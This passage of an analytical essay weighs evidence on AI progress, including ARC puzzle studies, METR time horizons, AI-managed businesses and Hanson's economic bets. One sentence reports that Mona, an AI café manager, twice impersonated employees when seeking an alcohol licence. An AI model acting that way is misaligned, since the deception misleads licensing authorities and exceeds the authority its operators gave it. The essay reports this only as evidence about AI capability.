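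In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), including Mitchell, used coloured grids instead of letters. The grids came from ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as inside and outside. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

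OpenAI's o3 solved 77% of the puzzles when it received the grids as numbers, compared with 73% for people. When it received images, it solved at most 29%. The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a wrong rule or one that fitted the examples by accident, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the objects by size and then by the arbitrary numbers that stood for their colours.

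These shortcuts matter, but most of o3's correct answers did not depend on them. In the setting where the researchers compared rules, o3 solved about 76% of the puzzles, and it solved about 55% of all the puzzles with the intended rule. People solved between 54% and 68% with the intended rule. That figure is a range because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers. When the puzzles were shown as images, o3 found the intended rule for 40% of them, more than it solved, so its failures came partly from trouble reading the images.

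In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested whether newer models could use a rule in several ways. They gave five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 400 puzzles from the original Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. The proprietary models produced the right grid 84 to 89% of the time. The harder test required a model to write a program for the rule, separate valid examples from invalid ones, invent an example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from a finished grid. The five models passed every part in 21 to 58% of attempts, but in only 1 to 8% on 50 new puzzles that the team made by hand.

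Passing five parts in a row is a demanding standard, which helps explain the drop to 8%. Someone who independently passes each part 90% of the time will pass all five only 59% of the time, and at 60% per part, the figure falls to 8%. The team had no formal human comparison for the new puzzles. It kept each puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could produce the right grid. Most of the models ran with low reasoning effort. The results are good evidence that the models understand rules unevenly, but they don't show how far the models are from people.

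For *ConceptARC at Scale* (November 2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues generated 1,600 new puzzles and tested only models that anyone can download. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of its answers right. It was good at finding the centre of things (83%) and poor at counting (33%). Every model solved all ten tests of the same rule in fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

The same study also tested a model from the previous generation, the slightly larger Qwen3-32B from 2025, which got only 10.5%. The puzzles did not exist when either model was trained, so neither could have remembered the answers. Alibaba may well have trained the newer model on similar puzzles, and skill with coloured grids may not carry over to other kinds of analogy. But a sixfold increase from one generation to the next is much faster than the quarter of a percentage point a year that Mitchell's answer implied.

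Analogies between distant subjects, such as comparing electric current with water, are harder to score. *ARCANA* (2026) introduces a benchmark for far analogies between real-world concepts because, it reports, researchers have done little systematic testing of them. AI may be much worse at these than at grid puzzles, so o3's 77% is not a reliable measure of the whole subfield. Still, 8.5% of the distance is probably far too low.

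### Explanation, teaching and grasping

The ConceptARC work is also relevant to Husfeldt's subfield, explanations that people can understand. In more than 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined, a model's answer followed from the rule it gave. The rule was often not the one people would use, but they could read it and see what it predicted. Some human participants' rules were too unclear to classify.

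Matching an answer doesn't prove that the stated rule produced it. In the PotARCin tests, models often contradicted a rule they had just written correctly as a program. Husfeldt's field may still be at an early stage if he meant a true account of how a system reached its decision, but a figure of less than 0.8% of the distance is not credible if he meant an explanation that a person can follow and check.

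Computer-assisted training is harder to judge. Cowen predicted in 2023 that language models would soon become much better tutors. Exams test whether a model knows a subject, but a tutor also has to find out what a student has misunderstood and keep the student working. A fair test would compare what students learn from a program with what they learn from a good human teacher. Exam scores do show that a program can now discuss an undergraduate subject competently, which seems like more progress than the 0.65 percentage points that Hall's answer allows for since 2013.

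These results don't test Dollar's estimate for grasping, since none of the systems had to pick anything up. He could be right that robots had covered less than 1% of the distance to human ability, and progress could still be slow. That would matter a great deal for an economy run by machines, but less for human-level AI defined as the ability to do nearly all mental tasks, which don't require grasping.

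### Running a business

Managing a business is mostly mental work, and AI is still bad at it. A manager has to decide what to pay attention to and may wait months to learn whether a decision was right, so AI companies have no quick way to check a model's choices during training.

Wiblin describes two real businesses that Andon Labs put under AI management. Mona, the AI manager of a café in Stockholm, hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and usually orders the food. It also invented a floor plan for an application to the police, ordered 120 eggs although the café cannot cook them, and twice impersonated employees to seek an alcohol licence. In two months, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The balance of a shop in San Francisco fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. The odd decisions are stronger evidence about the AI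 managers' ability than the losses, because new cafés and shops run by people often fail too.

AA-Briefcase, launched in mid-2026, tests models on a month of office work based on thousands of disorganised files. The best model fully completed only about 3% of the tasks. Another project, the AI Village, gave groups of models practical goals such as raising money or organising an event. The models raised $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a park.

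These results are a reasonable basis for expecting human-level AI later than people who look only at programming do. They don't support Hanson's rate, because AI has improved at this kind of work too. Vending-Bench 2 gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run. In mid-2025 models finished with about $1,000, and a year later with about $10,000. The test's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000. The models' profit therefore rose from about 1% of that player's to about 16% in a year. The simulation is artificial and the human figure is only an estimate. But even this slow case moved much faster than the 1% a year that Cardie saw in language, the highest rate in Hanson's survey among subfields that had not already reached human level.

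### General tests

METR's time horizon for an AI is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the AI completes half the time. Wiblin reports that it doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months after that. By July 2026 the best models often completed tasks that take a skilled person 12 to 24 hours, and METR had run out of tasks hard enough to measure the models properly.

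He has several reservations. METR's tasks are clearly specified and come mainly from software, the work that AI companies have tried hardest to automate. The people who set the times were new to the code, and an employee who knew it well might need only a tenth as long. A 50% success rate is also too low for most employers. METR's rule of thumb is that a model at that level always completes a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest.

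Even large corrections of this kind may not save a forecast of centuries. If every horizon is ten times too long, AI is 3.3 doublings behind where it seems to be, or 13 months at the recent pace, but its rate of improvement is the same. Wiblin's point about clean tasks is more serious, because AI might improve more slowly on messy tasks, and nobody has a measure that compares the two.

The horizon also shows why people can disagree about fractions of progress. Suppose human level means completing a 2,000-hour project, about a year's work. An AI with a 16-hour horizon has covered 0.8% of that, which is as pessimistic as any answer in Hanson's survey. But it has also completed about ten of the seventeen doublings needed to get there from one-minute tasks. The other seven would take a little over two years at four months each, or about four years at seven months each.

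The puzzles that Mitchell studied, ARC-AGI-1, were once hard for AI. The best program in a 2024 competition solved about 54% of them, and soon afterwards an early version of o3 solved 88% of a different set, as Beger and colleagues recount. Their paper *PotARCin* reports that models were close to the maximum score by 2026. ARC-AGI-2 uses more complex rules, and preliminary experiments by Beger and colleagues suggest that models have adapted too closely to the usual number codes for its colours. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the examples with interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When it launched in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. Because models can nearly master one ARC test and fail almost completely on a later one, neither score measures how close AI is to human level. But the rise on ARC-AGI-1 took only a few years.

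Open-ended research may be the most important case, because AI that could do it might speed up everything else. Wiblin describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos decisions that its researchers had already made. Mythos proposed a better direction in 64% of the cases where the researchers thought they had gone wrong, but in only 20% of those where they thought they had chosen well. AI systems that knew how each project had turned out judged the proposals. The 64% is easy to over-read, because decisions already thought to be mistakes are easier to improve on.

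In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, a well-known question in geometry. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, so few had tried to disprove it. The model worked through the possible ways to disprove it until one succeeded. The proof used a technique from a distant branch of mathematics, and useful analogies between such distant fields are rare. One success doesn't show that AI can choose good research questions or run a research programme.

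### The defence that tests overstate ability

A defender of the slow rate can accept all the scores above but deny that they measure what people care about. Companies train models for tests, training data may contain the answers, and AI does best on clear tasks with quick feedback. The poor results on the PotARCin team's new puzzles and the troubles of the café in Stockholm support this defence. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan adds that the public tends to misread higher benchmark scores as a sign that AI is about to take everyone's job.

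Many individual scores do exaggerate AI's ability, but defending the estimated rate of progress also requires explaining why the exaggeration grew. If a test has always made AI look twice as capable as it is, doubling the true ability still doubles the score. Tests would have had to become steadily more misleading, just fast enough to make nearly constant progress look rapid. This can happen when companies start to train for a particular test, but it would have to have happened across exams, professional tasks, programming and new puzzles.

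Tests would also have to exaggerate progress enormously. If AI has covered only 3.5 percentage points of the distance to human-level analogical reasoning since 2012, a test on which it rose from its 2012 level to a human one would exaggerate its progress about 27-fold. On ConceptARC, shortcuts explained only about a quarter of o3's correct answers.

Customer spending is another difficulty for the long forecasts. By mid-2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of more than $50 billion a year, according to Wiblin, and the price of renting an AI chip from 2022 had risen by half since December 2025. People may overpay for a fashionable product, and revenue does not show that AI can do whole jobs. But many programmers keep paying for AI, and they can check whether the code it writes works.

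Narayanan says that AI's capabilities are improving rapidly and that he is not an AI sceptic. He expects the delay to come from organisations, which he thinks have not really begun to rebuild themselves around AI, even in software. Someone can agree with him and still think Hanson's survey gave much too low a rate of progress.

### Bets on the economy

Hanson has a better record on how soon AI will change the economy. In 2014, during a wave of alarm about automation, Elon Musk warned of "something seriously dangerous" within five to ten years. Hanson (2014), in *AI Boom Bet Offers*, reasoned that if software were about to take over many jobs, firms would need far more computers. Computer and electronics hardware made up 1.56% of the US economy in 2012, and he offered 20-to-1 odds that this share would not rise above 5% by 2025. At those odds, he needed about a 95% chance of winning to break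 even.

One person took the bet for $50. Hanson also bet $1,200 against $100 from Chris Hallquist that labour's share of US income would not fall below 40% by 2025. He offered bets against a surge in computing degrees too. On 1 January 2025, Hanson added that he had won but that Hallquist was "nowhere to be found".

*Gross Domestic Product* (2025), a US Bureau of Economic Analysis series on FRED, puts the output of computer and electronics manufacturing at $300 billion in 2024, up from $231 billion in 2014. The 2024 figure was about 1% of the economy, so Hanson won easily. Output rose by only 3% from 2022 to 2024, when demand for AI chips took off.

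The series measures US factory output, while Hanson's argument was about what firms buy. American companies design most AI chips but have them made in Asia, so the series leaves out much of the boom. Hanson would almost certainly have won with a better measure too. The roughly $600 billion that Wiblin expects large technology companies to invest in AI in 2026 is only about 2% of US output, and part of it pays for buildings and power.

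These bets were a good way to answer people who expected mass automation by 2025, but they are weak evidence about human-level AI, because someone who expected it in 2040 could still have taken Hanson's side.

Caplan describes another bet, which will take longer to settle, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. He agreed to pay Karnofsky $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky pays him $1,000. Karnofsky can expect to gain if he thinks the chance of either outcome is above one in six. Output would have to grow by an average of 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years. If human-level AI arrived in 2040 and companies took five years to put it to work, Caplan could win this bet after losing the one about his exams.

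### Why a wrong rate does not settle the date

The evidence against Hanson's rate is strong for language and good for analogical reasoning. The table shows how a new rate would change the date, assuming that Mitchell's 5% was correct in 2012. It starts from an estimate of how far the subfield has come by now and extends the average pace since 2012.

| Distance covered by 2026 | Progress per year since 2012 | Human level at that pace |
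|---|---|---|
| 8.5% (the old rate) | 0.25 points | 2392 |
| 15% | 0.7 points | 2145 |
| 25% | 1.4 points | About 2079 |
| 40% | 2.5 points | 2050 |
| 60% | 3.9 points | 2036 |

An estimate of 15% moves the date two and a half centuries earlier, close to Hanson's 2150. An estimate of 25% gives the late 2070s and one of 60% gives the 2030s, but none of the tests can distinguish between them. Rejecting the slowest rate is therefore much easier than choosing a new date.

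The estimated distance to human-level AI may also need revising. When a model can solve puzzles but can't run a café, people learn that running a café requires something more, and a researcher might fairly conclude that the old estimate of 5% was too high. Changing the goal after every success would make the forecast impossible to test, but others can check the new estimate if the researcher names the missing ability and says how to measure it.

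The recent pace of progress also may not last. An AI researcher told Wiblin that some work that took a year of a doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon, but that the field as a whole had only progressed at a roughly constant rate because the problems had become harder. If the supply of chips and money also stops growing so quickly, progress could slow sharply and human-level AI could still be centuries away. A forecaster who believes that has to predict the slowdown and explain why it would happen.
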